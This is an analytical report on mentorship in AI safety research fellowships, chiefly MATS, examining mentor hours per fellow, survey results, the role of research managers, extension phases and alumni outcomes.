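# How much mentor time AI safety fellows need

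## What fellowships ask of mentors, and why mentors are scarce

An AI safety research fellowship is a short, funded programme in which someone new to the field does a project under an experienced researcher. AI safety is the study of how to prevent advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and fellowships have become the usual way into the field. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish technical fellowships in 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring in the field.

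MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit that operates in Berkeley and London, is the largest of these programmes. It started with a small pilot in late 2021 and had 631 alumni when it opened applications for its Winter 2027 cohort. Its mentors are researchers at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, who supervise fellows alongside their own work. Many give each fellow only an hour or two a week. It is unclear whether that is enough to turn a newcomer into a researcher, and the answer affects how many people the field can train, because experienced mentors are hard to find.

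### How MATS works

MATS organizes each cohort into streams, groups of fellows who work on one research agenda under one or more mentors. Applicants choose which streams to apply to. Applicants and mentors rank each other, and a matching process turns the rankings into a single offer, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Mentors have a large say in who gets in. Most set their own questions and tests, and in the Winter 2023-24 cohort individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. In its review of that cohort, MATS said it leaves the choice to mentors mainly because it considers them the best judges of who can contribute to their projects.

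The main programme takes 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, although the Autumn 2026 cohort lasted ten (MATS, 2026). Fellows usually submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at the end. They can then apply for an extension of six to 12 months, in which they continue their projects with more independence. MATS (2026) estimated that the extension makes up roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. Applicants need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, so mentors help decide which fellows stay as well as teaching them. About 80% of applicants get in.

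### An hour a week

MATS currently tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus more frequent contact on Slack, and warns applicants that support varies by project and mentor. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), the MATS staff who reviewed the Summer 2023 programme, wrote that mentors often have only about one to two hours a week to talk with fellows about the technical side of their research. "Light-touch mentorship" means supervising a full-time fellow on this scale. The first figure is a minimum for applicants to expect and the second is a rough description by staff, so neither measures how much time fellows received.

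In a 12-week programme of 40 hours a week, a fellow works 480 hours. One hour a week with a mentor comes to 12 hours, or 2.5% of the total, and two hours a week comes to 5%. But a mentor who meets four fellows for two hours each spends eight hours a week in meetings, a fifth of a normal working week, not counting time spent answering messages or reading drafts.

Group meetings change this sum, and mentors arrange them differently, as the stream descriptions that MATS published for Summer 2026 show. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, planned one scheduled hour a week for the whole group, with extra meetings as needed. A stream on the theoretical foundations of AI agents offered each fellow a private hour a week plus a two-hour group meeting. With three fellows, that would take five hours of the mentor's week and give each fellow three hours, two of them shared.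 The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group in Berkeley, promised at least an hour with a mentor and noted that two to three hours was not uncommon. "An hour a week" can therefore mean a private meeting or an hour shared with other fellows, and the difference probably matters a good deal to the fellow.

Other fellowships also pair people with individual mentors. Anthropic's began with a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, who would work 40 hours a week for six months with mentors from the company's research staff. For its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic again offered "direct mentorship" and a process for matching fellows with projects and mentors. Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, also provides a mentor, and other programmes in the field include Pivotal and ERA. The MATS minimum may not apply at any of these fellowships. Total mentor time also depends on a fellowship's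 length. At one hour a week, a fellow would get about 26 hours with a mentor over six months, compared with 12 hours over 12 weeks, though the share of the fellow's working time would be the same.

### Why mentors ration their time

The people best able to supervise research are usually busy doing their own. In Winter 2023-24, MATS asked its mentors how taking on one more fellow would have affected their work. Of those mentors, 95% said they would have made less progress on their own projects, and 20% said they would have had less time for their existing fellows. The cohort had only 20 or so mentors, so that 20% is about four people, and answers to hypothetical questions are always a bit unreliable. The survey probably understates the problem, because researchers who found mentoring too demanding had presumably already declined to do it.

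Mentors also benefit from mentoring. The benefits they named most often in that survey included helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor and advancing their own projects. A good fellow working on the mentor's agenda makes up for some of the time the mentor puts in. But the weekly meetings start immediately, and the fellow's help comes late, if at all.

Mentors also spend time choosing fellows, which the weekly figures don't include. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, took 30 people through a month-long training phase that winter to pick ten. Other mentors read applications by hand to decide who should take a programming test, because MATS's budget for the outside firm that ran the test covered only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants.

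The same scarcity affects what happens to fellows afterwards. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. He reported that a major bottleneck for technical organisations was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. Even organisations with money to hire could grow only so fast, because each senior researcher can supervise a limited number of juniors well.

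Employers respond by becoming very choosy. They look for people who need little supervision, often experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute straight away. They also put great weight on a reference from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate, since a bad hire would use up supervision they cannot spare. A large part of what a fellowship offers is such a reference, from a senior researcher who has watched the fellow work for three months. Some employers found even three months too short to reliably tell fellows who were truly independent from those who did well only under close supervision.

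That complaint complicates the case for more mentor time. If employers want people who can work alone, a fellowship with one meeting a week may test that ability better than one with daily guidance, but it may also teach it less well. Employers told Teichman that the hardest skill to find was research taste, meaning judgement about which questions to pursue, how to scope them and what to prioritise. It isn't clear that people acquire this by being left alone.

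The interviews are useful but limited evidence. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman presented the results as a synthesis of impressions, mostly without counting how many interviewees held each view. Fewer of the interviews dealt with governance, so the findings are firmer for technical work. MATS also has an interest in hearing that employers rely on fellowships. Some larger organisations were an exception, in that they had the capacity to take on more people but could not get the posts approved internally.

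Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, gave a similar account in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. This is hardly independent confirmation, since Kidd also helped edit the interview report. He argued that in fast-growing teams, the main question about a candidate becomes whether the person is good enough to justify the extra management. One manager in Anthropic's alignment team had 18 people reporting to them, which would leave little time for a newcomer who needs several hours a week.

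### Mentors or money?

MATS staff have often described mentor time as the limit on the programme's growth. Rocket and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were "principally bottlenecked on mentor time", but also that a lack of funding had capped the number of fellows that summer. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if mentors had no time for more fellows, extra money would not have added any places.

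The following winter, MATS cut the fellows' stipend from $40 to $30 an hour and estimated that the saving paid for about 18 more fellows in a cohort of 63. The mentors had room for them, and most still received fewer fellows than they had asked for, although some got their full number and two got more. This is fairly clean evidence that, for most of that cohort, funding was a tighter limit than mentor capacity.

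The gap was wider a year later. For the Winter 2024-25 programme, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors, and together they expected to take 223 fellows. MATS planned for 80, so the applicants appeared to be offering almost three times as much mentoring as the programme could use.

Willing mentors are not necessarily good ones, and they could easily have overstated how many fellows they would take. MATS asked 12 advisors from across the field to rate the prospective mentors out of ten. It generally accepted those who scored seven or more, and took some of those between five and seven to keep a variety of research areas. Some of the 223 places would therefore have been with mentors whom the advisors did not rate highly. But MATS chose those cut-offs partly to fit the 80 fellows it expected to admit. With more money it could have set them lower, though it is unclear how much lower before the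 quality of mentoring suffered.

MATS's appeals to donors are consistent with this. Before the Summer 2025 programme, Kidd wrote that MATS could add more mentors and fellows at $35,000 per fellow, and that earlier donations had paid for about 11 extra places. In the next round of fundraising, Kidd described the programme as "well-funded" but sought more money to expand its cohorts from 100 to 120, at $40,800 per additional fellow. People asking for donations have good reason to say that they lack money. Still, MATS included the expansion to 120 in its plans for Summer 2026, so it evidently expected to find enough mentors.

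The best reading is that money has limited how many fellows MATS admits, mentor time limits how much attention each of them gets, and a shortage of senior staff at employers limits how many find a job afterwards. A donor can fix the shortage of money fairly quickly, but the other two depend on how many experienced researchers there are and what else they have to do. Other fellowships may be limited by a high bar for applicants, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many admit fewer people than they have room for.

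### More mentors, or busier ones?

A programme can grow by recruiting more mentors or by giving each mentor more fellows, though the second would be worrying because it would spread the same hours more thinly. By its own counts, MATS has clearly grown by recruiting mentors. In Summer 2022, seven mentors shared 31 fellows. By Summer 2025, 57 mentors, chosen from 115 applicants, shared 98 fellows.

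| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | about 2.3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Between Summer 2023 and Summer 2025, the number of MATS fellows rose by about 60%, while the number of mentors nearly quadrupled. If each mentor had still taken four fellows, the 2025 cohort would have had 228. MATS gave two different totals for its mentors in Winter 2023-24, and the Summer 2024 figures come from *Sunishchal Dev*, its profile of a former fellow, but neither issue affects the trend.

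The ratio exaggerates how much lighter a mentor's load has become. Many of the 100 mentors for Summer 2026 belong to what MATS calls the "megastream", where researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and other organisations supervise projects together. Each project there has one primary mentor, and its co-mentors may be closely involved or may only attend meetings as needed, so a project with two mentors doesn't necessarily get twice as much supervision as a project with one.

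The average number of fellows per mentor also doesn't show what a typical fellow experiences, because large streams contain more of the fellows. When MATS counted co-mentors as one mentor, the median fellow in Winter 2024-25 was due to share a mentor with two others, up from one in Summer 2024. The typical fellow's group therefore grew at least once while the programme was adding mentors.

The mentor time promised to fellows has not risen as the number of fellows per mentor has fallen. Staff spoke of one to two hours a week when each mentor had four fellows on average, and the minimum is still one hour now that the average is close to one fellow. Some of the newer mentors may have agreed to take part because the commitment was so small.

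## Whether fellows find one to two hours a week enough

In the one MATS cohort with precise figures, fellows typically received about twice the promised minimum of one hour a week. After the Winter 2023-24 programme, MATS asked fellows how long their mentors spent communicating with them each week. The median answer was 2.0 hours and the mean was 3.0. Comparable figures for later cohorts do not seem to be public.

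The mean was higher than the median because some fellows received much more time than the rest. If five fellows get 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 8 hours a week, for example, the mean is 3 hours and the median is 2. Without the fellow who gets 8 hours, the mean falls to 1.75. The median is therefore a better guide to what a new fellow should expect.

"Communicating" probably covers more than meetings, since mentors also answer messages and comment on drafts. A team of mentors at New York University, for example, promised each project a one-hour meeting a week, detailed feedback on drafts, and replies on Slack, usually within 48 hours. A fellow who reported two hours might have had a one-hour meeting and an hour of messages and comments.

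The previous summer's mentors fell into two clusters, one of which spent much more time communicating with fellows than the other. About half of the fellows told Rocket and colleagues that their mentor discussed only the high-level details of the project, while the other half had mentors who discussed how to implement it. The time mentors spent communicating wasn't correlated with how detailed the discussions were. Some fellows presumably had long conversations about strategy with a mentor who never looked at their code, so hours are only a rough measure of help.

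### Satisfied fellows who wanted more

Fellows were mostly happy with their mentors, rating them 8.0 out of ten on average in Summer 2023 and 8.1 the following winter. They also thought they had become better researchers. In the winter cohort, fellows' ratings of their own research taste rose by an average of 1.35 points on a ten-point scale. By the end, far fewer of them named a lack of mentorship as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, one of the largest drops for any obstacle.

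This is decent evidence that light-touch mentorship is worth having, but weaker evidence that it is enough, because a fellow can rate a mentor highly and still want more time. One fellow called the time their mentor gave extremely valuable, but also wrote, "It would have been wonderful if she had had more time to offer". Lack of mentorship also became less of an obstacle, but that would probably have happened at one hour a week or at five. People who arrived without a mentor now had one, and many of them would keep that mentor through the extension.

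The improvement in research taste is hard to attribute to mentors specifically, because fellows also spent ten weeks doing research full time. One of that winter's mentors told MATS that people get good at research partly by spending a lot of time on it, including time on projects that fail. If so, fellows would have improved a fair amount with very little supervision.

The complaints are more specific than the ratings. One fellow in a remote arrangement met their mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes during the last two or three weeks, and spent most of that time giving updates. They got almost no help on Slack and did the project largely alone, with some help from others. Another fellow had a mentor who knew the project only at a high level. That fellow liked the freedom but wanted the mentor to be more involved, and made up for it by talking to other fellows and a research manager. A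 third had two mentors and still felt "mostly on my own", because the direction of the research was so open-ended.

MATS chose these comments to illustrate different levels of satisfaction, so we can't tell from them how common such experiences were. They do suggest that total hours are only part of the problem. The third fellow also clashed with one mentor, who wanted them to get on with coding when they wanted to discuss the bigger picture. The fellow realised this too late. Extra meetings might not have helped much if the two still disagreed about what the meetings were for.

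The happiest fellows often described frequent contact with their mentors. One mentor read a fellow's updates every day, answered questions, sent new ideas several times a week and helped write the paper. A mentor could do some of this in ten minutes a day, or less than an hour over a working week.

In Summer 2023, 55% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or definitely not give them more time if they asked. Mentors were slightly more encouraging the following winter, when MATS asked whether they would have spent extra time on the help that research managers were providing. Of the small group who answered, 57% said probably not and 43% said they probably or almost certainly would have. Fellows may be too reluctant to ask, since their mentor also judges whether they should stay in the programme.

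### How much of the value comes from mentors?

In Summer 2023, 61% of fellows credited their mentor with at least half the value of MATS. In Winter 2023-24, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. The two surveys asked different questions, so these figures don't show whether fellows came to value mentorship less.

In the summer survey, fellows estimated what share of the programme's total value came from their mentor. In the winter survey, they placed each part of the programme in one of four categories, from "little or no value added" to "most valuable part of MATS". A fellow who credited the mentor with half the value might well have chosen the second-highest category, "significant portion", especially if they valued their peers just as much. The median fellow put mentorship in that category. Of the 61 people who answered, 15 didn't call anything the most valuable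 part, and roughly half of the rest chose mentorship. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether mentors became more or less useful between the two cohorts.

Answers in the summer survey varied widely, and the range is more informative than the headline figure. One fellow credited more than 90% of the value to time with the mentor, who noticed slight misconceptions as they talked about the research. Another credited 20% to a mentor who mostly listened but introduced the team to other researchers and reviewed its paper. Several fellows rated their mentors highly but credited them with little of the value, usually because they had got so much from other people in the programme.

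Rocket and colleagues also found that two groups of fellows credited their mentors most, after controlling for how highly they rated them. One was fellows who would otherwise have spent the summer working at an alignment organisation. They probably knew people in the field already, so the programme's other contacts were less useful to them. The other was fellows who saw their publication record as an obstacle at the start of the programme but not at the end. Fellows who credited their mentors less tended to report more benefit from productivity coaching and more improvement in explaining how their research would reduce risks from AI.

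Rocket and colleagues took the finding on publications to mean that mentors were especially valuable to fellows who published. That is plausible, but fellows whose projects happened to go well may also have given their mentors more credit. With only 60 fellows in the cohort, a few such patterns could also easily appear by chance.

### The same hour in a PhD

Doctoral students also learn research under a supervisor who has other work to do, but they have much longer to learn it. An hour a week comes to 138 hours over a three-year PhD with 46 working weeks a year, compared with 12 hours in a 12-week fellowship. A PhD supervisor can spend the first few months teaching a student the basics and still have years to benefit, whereas a fellowship mentor who did the same would reach the end of the programme before the project had properly begun.

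Mistakes also use up a larger share of a short project. Two weeks spent on an idea that an expert would have rejected is a sixth of a fellow's programme, compared with a little over 1% of a three-year PhD. With one meeting a week, up to a week can pass before the mentor notices such a mistake, and longer if the meeting is mostly a progress report.

In a MATS stream in early 2026, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic met their fellows every Thursday. Each project got just under an hour to present the week's experiments and plan the next ones. The mentors were engaged and their feedback was precise and useful, but fellows sometimes learned on Thursday that a full day's work could never have succeeded. Both mentors had full-time jobs and could answer questions on Slack only intermittently, so a fellow who replied quickly to a message might get a few minutes of advice that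 saved days. For a short project, two half-hour meetings a week may well be better than a single hour.

Fellows need different amounts of help. In Winter 2023-24, 28% of fellows had a PhD or were studying for one, while others had no research degree. Someone who has already run several projects can probably get much more out of an hour a week, because they can solve most of the routine problems themselves and save the meeting for the hard ones.

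### More weeks, fewer meetings

Mentors usually meet fellows less often during the extension phase, so it roughly tests whether fellows can manage with less supervision. In MATS's surveys and interviews, fellows from the four-month extension that began in April 2024 generally felt that they had only started to build momentum in the ten-week main programme and were far from having publishable results. About 75% of fellows in the extension went on to release their work in some form, such as a paper, blog post or codebase.

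Later records support the same conclusion. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counted the fellows from each cohort who had at least one publication after the programme. The table separates those who left after the main programme from those who continued into the extension.

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
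| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024-25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In all four cohorts, fellows who did the extension were more likely to publish. Mentors had endorsed these fellows, and the programme had picked them partly for the strength of their projects, so many of them might have published anyway. If the extra time explains the difference, that would suggest a fellow trying to finish a paper needs extra weeks more than extra meetings.

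The extension also showed some limits of working alone. Fellows often had to solve technical problems by trial and error. Most saw this as a normal part of research, but others wanted technical mentoring or someone to program with. When MATS followed up 18 of them about five months after the extension ended, 11 (61%) were working full time on AI safety and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of one of them succeeding. Another hour a week with a mentor probably would not have changed that result much, given how few such jobs there were, though it might have helped fellows who lacked technical experience.

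### Where alumni end up

In January 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. An earlier announcement gave the same percentage for alumni who graduated before 2025, so the January figure may also leave out more recent cohorts.

MATS had found something similar in the first half of 2024, when it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who answered, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since starting MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. These are good results for people who were mostly new to the field a year or two earlier.

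But only 46% of alumni answered (72 of about 157), and people whose careers are going well are usually more willing to answer a career survey. Of the 72 respondents, 56 were doing alignment work. The true share among all alumni would be 36% if none of the nonrespondents were doing such work and 90% if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but we can't tell from the survey where between them the true share lies. The newer figure may be less biased, because MATS said in 2024 that it was also tracing alumni individually, mostly through public information.

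Better records would not remove the effect of selection, because some of what looks like the result of good mentoring was there before the fellow met the mentor. MATS accepts a small fraction of its applicants and looks for people who are already capable and motivated. In Winter 2023-24, 37% of fellows said that without MATS they would most likely have spent the winter on alignment research anyway, and about a third of those expected that they would still have had a mentor. MATS also built a statistical model to predict which fellows would publish, using only information from their applications, such as education and coding test scores. Given one fellow who later published and one who did not, the model picked the right one between 72% and 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MATS tested the model on the same small groups it had used to build it, so its real accuracy is probably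 lower.

MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025. Of the 123 respondents, 32 said that improving their skills had helped them, 30 credited a stronger résumé, 24 the connections they made and 21 a reference from their mentor. The respondents were disproportionately successful alumni, so the results are better evidence of what can help than of how often it does. A mentor could probably learn enough from a weekly meeting to write a reference, even if the meeting were too short to teach the fellow much. A programme could therefore succeed at placing fellows in jobs while giving them less training than they need.

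### Do more hours lead to better results?

No published analysis appears to relate mentors' hours to what their fellows achieved. The closest evidence is MATS's remark in the 2024 alumni survey that the mentors alumni found less valuable generally had very limited time or less mentoring experience, while the most valuable ones had more of both. This fits the complaints from fellows and is probably right. But it doesn't separate the effect of time from that of experience, and experienced mentors might be more useful even in the same number of hours.

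MATS (2026) summarised 31 analyses of its applicants and fellows, based on application scores, mentors' evaluations and publications. Mentor hours do not feature in the main findings, but one finding may offer indirect evidence on whether more mentor time helps. Mentors' average evaluation of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in each of the four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026, although the average number of fellows per mentor fell between the first and third cohorts. If fellows in smaller groups had received much more attention, and attention made a big difference, the scores should have risen. However, it is unclear whether mentors with fewer fellows spent more time with each one, and new mentors may have judged fellows by different standards.

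Even a direct comparison of hours and results would be hard to interpret. Mentors may spend more time with promising fellows because their projects are going well, which would make mentoring look more effective than it is, or they may spend it rescuing projects in trouble, which would make mentoring look less effective. Application scores would help separate these effects, since MATS records them before the mentoring starts. A fairer test would be to give randomly chosen fellows a second weekly meeting and compare their work with the other fellows' work a year later. MATS staff have said that a fellow's impact is difficult to judge until three to 12 months after the programme, so a survey in the final week would be too early.

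## Research managers: what they do and how much they help

A programme that is short of mentor time can hire research managers to do part of a mentor's job. At MATS, a research manager meets fellows regularly to help them plan, get past obstacles and communicate with their mentor. The mentor still supervises the research. In Pivotal's nine-week fellowship in London, each fellow has a weekly meeting with a mentor and weekly support from a research manager.

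### From private coaching to weekly reports

The research manager role at MATS grew out of a coaching service called Scholar Support. In Summer 2023, five coaches offered fellows optional one-to-one sessions on research planning, productivity, careers and communication, and did not share what fellows told them with the mentors. Rocket and colleagues wanted fellows to be able to say they were stuck to someone who had no part in evaluating them.

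Confidential coaching gave fellows somewhere safe to admit problems, but only if they booked a session. Of the 60 fellows, 49 did so at least once, and ten of them accounted for half of all the hours. The coaches didn't usually meet mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor might see different coaches, and neither coach would notice that both fellows had the same complaint. Because the sessions were strictly confidential, mentors didn't hear about problems they could have fixed, and coaches gave advice without knowing what the mentor wanted from the project.

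In autumn 2023, MATS tried a different approach with the fellows of Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. A staff member in London met each fellow every week, whether or not they had asked for help. The fellow described the project's progress and main obstacles, how much computing power they were using or needed, and any feedback for Perez. The staff member summarised the answers in a weekly report to Perez, which fellows could edit before he saw it. Perez told MATS that the notes added "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and that he wished they had started sooner.

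MATS made research management its main form of support the following winter. One mentor's enthusiasm is weak evidence for changing a whole programme, especially as a mentor with several fellows has the most to gain from a single report on all of them, but other mentors later described similar benefits. One switched from group to individual meetings because fellows asked for it through their research manager. Another said the manager's weekly meetings brought up small problems that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later, if at all.

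Fellows lose some privacy when research managers report to mentors. A fellow might tell a confidential coach that they had wasted two weeks, but not tell someone who writes to their mentor. MATS planned to share information only with the fellow's consent, and it has a separate community manager for conflicts and personal difficulties. This is a sensible compromise, but the mentor is no better informed if the fellow withholds what the mentor most needs to know.

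Fellows may also never learn to keep a supervisor informed, because their research manager does it for them. Most will have no research manager in their next job. But learning this takes time away from a very short project, so it may be best for managers to write the reports at first and hand the task over later.

### The time involved

Cameron Holmes, a research manager in London in 2025, described the job in *About my Job*. Holmes met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week to discuss progress, well-being, plans for experiments, goals for the next week and what to ask the mentor. Follow-up took roughly another hour per fellow on average, though some weeks took much more than others. It included commenting on drafts, preparing notes for the mentor with anything sensitive removed, and helping with job applications. Most of these fellows were in the extension phase, so the pattern in the main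 programme may differ.

Research managers at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, spent more time on each fellow in 2023. They allowed an hour for the weekly meeting and half an hour to prepare for it, plus up to three hours for feedback, discussion and informal conversation, so a fellow could easily get more time from a research manager than from a mentor.

A MATS research manager wrote in *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months at MATS* (2026) that mentors by default meet fellows for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the past week's research and the next week's tasks. The manager helps with everything else, including sleep. Those 30 minutes are half the minimum that MATS tells applicants to expect. We can't tell from one manager's description how common such short meetings are, but if they are common, research managers may be partly replacing mentor time instead of adding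 to it.

### What fellows and mentors reported

After the Winter 2023-24 programme, MATS asked fellows and mentors how much research management had helped them. Of the 56 fellows who completed the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. Judging by the totals MATS published, about 15 mentors answered.

| Estimated benefit over the programme | Fellows: median (mean) | Mentors: median (mean) |
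|---|---|---|
| Extra work accomplished | 10% (14%) | 10% (12%) |
| Extra productive hours | 10 (21) | 4 (8.9) |
| Grant they would value equally | $1,000 ($1,711) | $3,000 ($5,900) |

The fellows' first two answers are somewhat inconsistent. That winter's programme lasted ten weeks, or 400 hours at 40 hours a week, so ten extra hours is a gain of 2.5%. A fellow would have needed 40 extra hours to accomplish 10% more just by working longer.

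Better direction could explain the gap. A manager's questions might lead a fellow to drop an experiment that would have taken most of a week and taught them nothing. The fellow would get more done in the same number of hours, and might not count any of those hours as extra. The missing 30 hours are less than a week's work, so one such decision during the programme would be enough to account for them. Some fellows may also have counted only their best hours as productive. If those came to 20 hours a week, ten more over the whole programme would be a gain of 5%.

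The simpler explanation is that both answers are guesses. Fellows had to imagine the same ten weeks without a research manager, and ten is a convenient number for either question. We also don't know whether they subtracted the time they spent in the meetings, which would be five hours at half an hour a week. A typical gain between 2.5% and 10% seems plausible, but we can't narrow that range further with this survey.

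The mentors' answers are easier to reconcile. A mentor who gives three fellows two hours a week each spends 60 hours with them over ten weeks. Saving four of those hours is a gain of about 7%, which is close to the 10% that mentors reported, assuming they were thinking only of their mentoring.

Fellows don't seem to have gained more from research management than from the coaching it replaced. In Summer 2023, the median fellow who used Scholar Support and answered the question reported eight extra productive hours over eight weeks. The following winter, the figure was ten hours over ten weeks, so the gain was an hour a week both times. Fellows were also equally likely to recommend the two services, at 7.9 out of ten. But the summer figures come only from fellows who had chosen to book a session, whereas nearly everyone had a research manager in the winter. The change probably gave more fellows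 a similar benefit, and gave mentors one they had not had before.

### Would mentors have done it themselves?

Research managers would add less than these figures suggest if mentors would have given the same help when asked. All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of the value themselves, but 57% (about eight people) would probably not have spent the time.

Only 7% of fellows, or about four people, thought their mentor would probably or certainly have stepped in and provided better support than the research manager did.

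A mentor who is willing to help may never find out that a fellow is struggling, because the fellow worries about how asking will look. Scheduled meetings with a research manager avoid this problem, since every fellow has them and attending one doesn't single anyone out. This seems to be a stronger argument for research managers than the hours they save, particularly for the fellows who need help but are least likely to ask for it.

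### Does a manager add a fellow's worth of research?

Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, made a larger estimate in a post by several MATS research managers. By then, fellows reported that research management helped them get 18% more done on average. If a manager has about six fellows, their combined gain is 6 × 0.18 = 1.08, slightly more than one average fellow's output. Filan thought it plausible but not obvious that the figures could be taken at face value.

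The result depends heavily on the percentage. With a gain of 10%, the median from Winter 2023-24, a manager with six fellows would add only 0.6 of a fellow's output. That winter's average of 14% is a fairer comparison, because Filan also used an average, and it gives 0.84. Averages are right for estimating total output, but a few extreme answers may account for much of the 18%. One former fellow commented on the post that a research manager had improved their productivity and later outcomes by more than 100%. One answer of 100% and five of 10% would average 25%.

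MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) lists a salary of $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley. Twelve weeks' pay is about $30,000 to $42,000, not counting benefits or the time between cohorts, which is close to the $40,800 MATS has asked donors for per additional fellow. On Filan's figures, hiring a manager and admitting another fellow produce about the same amount of research per dollar, while on the lower figure, admitting the fellow produces more. But each new fellow also needs a mentor's time, while a manager saves some, so a programme with enough money and too few mentors might reasonably hire the manager anyway.

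Managers could also take on more fellows. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, a job advertisement from 2026, described a part-time role guiding eight to 14 people. At an hour and a half per fellow each week, as in Holmes's account, 14 fellows would take 21 hours. That would fill a part-time job and leave little room for emergencies, so each fellow might well benefit less.

All of these calculations rest on people's guesses about what they would have done without help. No fellowship appears to have published a comparison between similar fellows with and without a research manager. Some mentors in Winter 2023-24 had no research manager, which would have allowed a rough comparison, although their fellows may have needed more or less help than other fellows. A better test would be to take the streams whose mentors were happy to work with or without a research manager, and assign managers to some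 of them at random.

### Planning, accountability and technical judgement

Research managers can take over much of the work that doesn't require knowing the research area well. They can break a project into weekly goals, check whether the fellow met them, help with conflicts between teammates and explain what a report should contain. Some are probably better at this than mentors. When Rocket and colleagues asked users of Scholar Support how much of its value their mentor could have provided with more time, 35% said little or none, and 15% said nearly all.

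This help also makes the mentor's hour more useful. If the mentor already has a summary of the week, the fellow can skip the progress report and spend the meeting on the hardest question. In Winter 2023-24, one mentor said that a research manager had helped a fellow structure various reports, which left the mentor free to concentrate on their content.

A mentor's technical judgement is harder for a research manager to replace. Most ERA fellows found discussing the substance of their research considerably more valuable with their mentors than with their research managers, though most found the discussions with managers somewhat useful. Some complained that the managers were too junior. At MATS, 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience.

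Holmes argued that a manager doesn't always need a deep understanding of the project, because just asking about priorities and uncertainties can help a fellow think. But he warned that too much support and too little criticism early on could lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments. A manager without technical knowledge may struggle to spot these, especially if the fellow sounds confident. The manager can make sure the fellow asks the mentor, but this helps only if the mentor has time to answer.

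The value also depends on the fellow. One experienced researcher working alone at MATS said the meetings were mostly not a good use of time, while another fellow would have liked a research manager during their PhD. In the Winter 2023-24 survey, the median fellow said research management provided a small portion of the programme's value and mentorship a significant portion. In the 2025 alumni survey, 13 of the 123 respondents said one-to-one support from MATS staff had helped them, fewer than the 21 who credited a reference from their mentor. Some respondents had attended before MATS offered research management.

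### When mentors step back

Research managers seem to matter more in the extension phase. For the extension that began in April 2024, MATS offered every fellow a research manager by default and had two working full-time in London. It found their help more useful than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved. The managers held weekly meetings and helped fellows prepare conference papers, which suited people who already had a research direction and needed to finish a project.

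The evidence comes from 16 survey responses, a follow-up with 18 fellows, and discussions with MATS's own staff. Junior fellows with little experience of being managed were sometimes unsure what to ask for, and others wanted managers to be more proactive so that nobody was overlooked. MATS did not initially put one group of new fellows in touch with the former fellow whose research they were extending, which a manager could have done by email without any expertise in the subject.

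Holmes thought managers could give more research guidance during the extension. Their technical background therefore matters more then, when fellows have the least access to their mentors. In 2024, after mentors asked for managers with more research experience, MATS said such experience would be a key factor in hiring. In its 2026 advertisement, MATS asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and two to five years' work in some combination of project management, research management, people management, technical research, governance and mentoring. A PhD and experience in technical AI safety research are desirable but not required.

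An applicant could therefore meet the formal requirements without having done any research. Managers' backgrounds vary widely. Filan has a PhD-level background in AI from Berkeley, while Holmes spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. MATS looks for people who can specialise in theory, engineering, management or communication, so two fellows with equally busy mentors could get very different help. A fellow whose mentor discusses only the project's broad direction may need a manager who can review code, while one with a very hands-on mentor may benefit more from help with planning.

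## Peers and team projects as additions to mentor time

Fellows can also learn from one another, which takes none of the mentor's time. In MATS's Winter 2023-24 survey, half of the fellows who did not call mentorship the most valuable part of the programme chose their peers instead.

The 50% describes a fairly small group, since only about 38 fellows left mentorship out of the top category, including the 15 who put nothing in it. If the 50% refers to all 38, then 19 fellows chose their peers. If it leaves out the 15, only about 12 did, or one in five respondents. The figure also excludes anyone who put both their mentor and their peers at the top, which the survey seems to have allowed. Peers clearly mattered to many fellows, but we can't say exactly how many.

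Peers are most useful for problems with quick feedback. If a fellow's code fails two days before the next mentor meeting, a peer may spot the bug in five minutes, and both will know immediately whether the fix worked. Peers can also point out where a draft's argument is hard to follow. They are less able to judge whether a project deserves three months of work, because finding out may take most of that time and newcomers have rarely seen enough projects succeed and fail to make a good guess.

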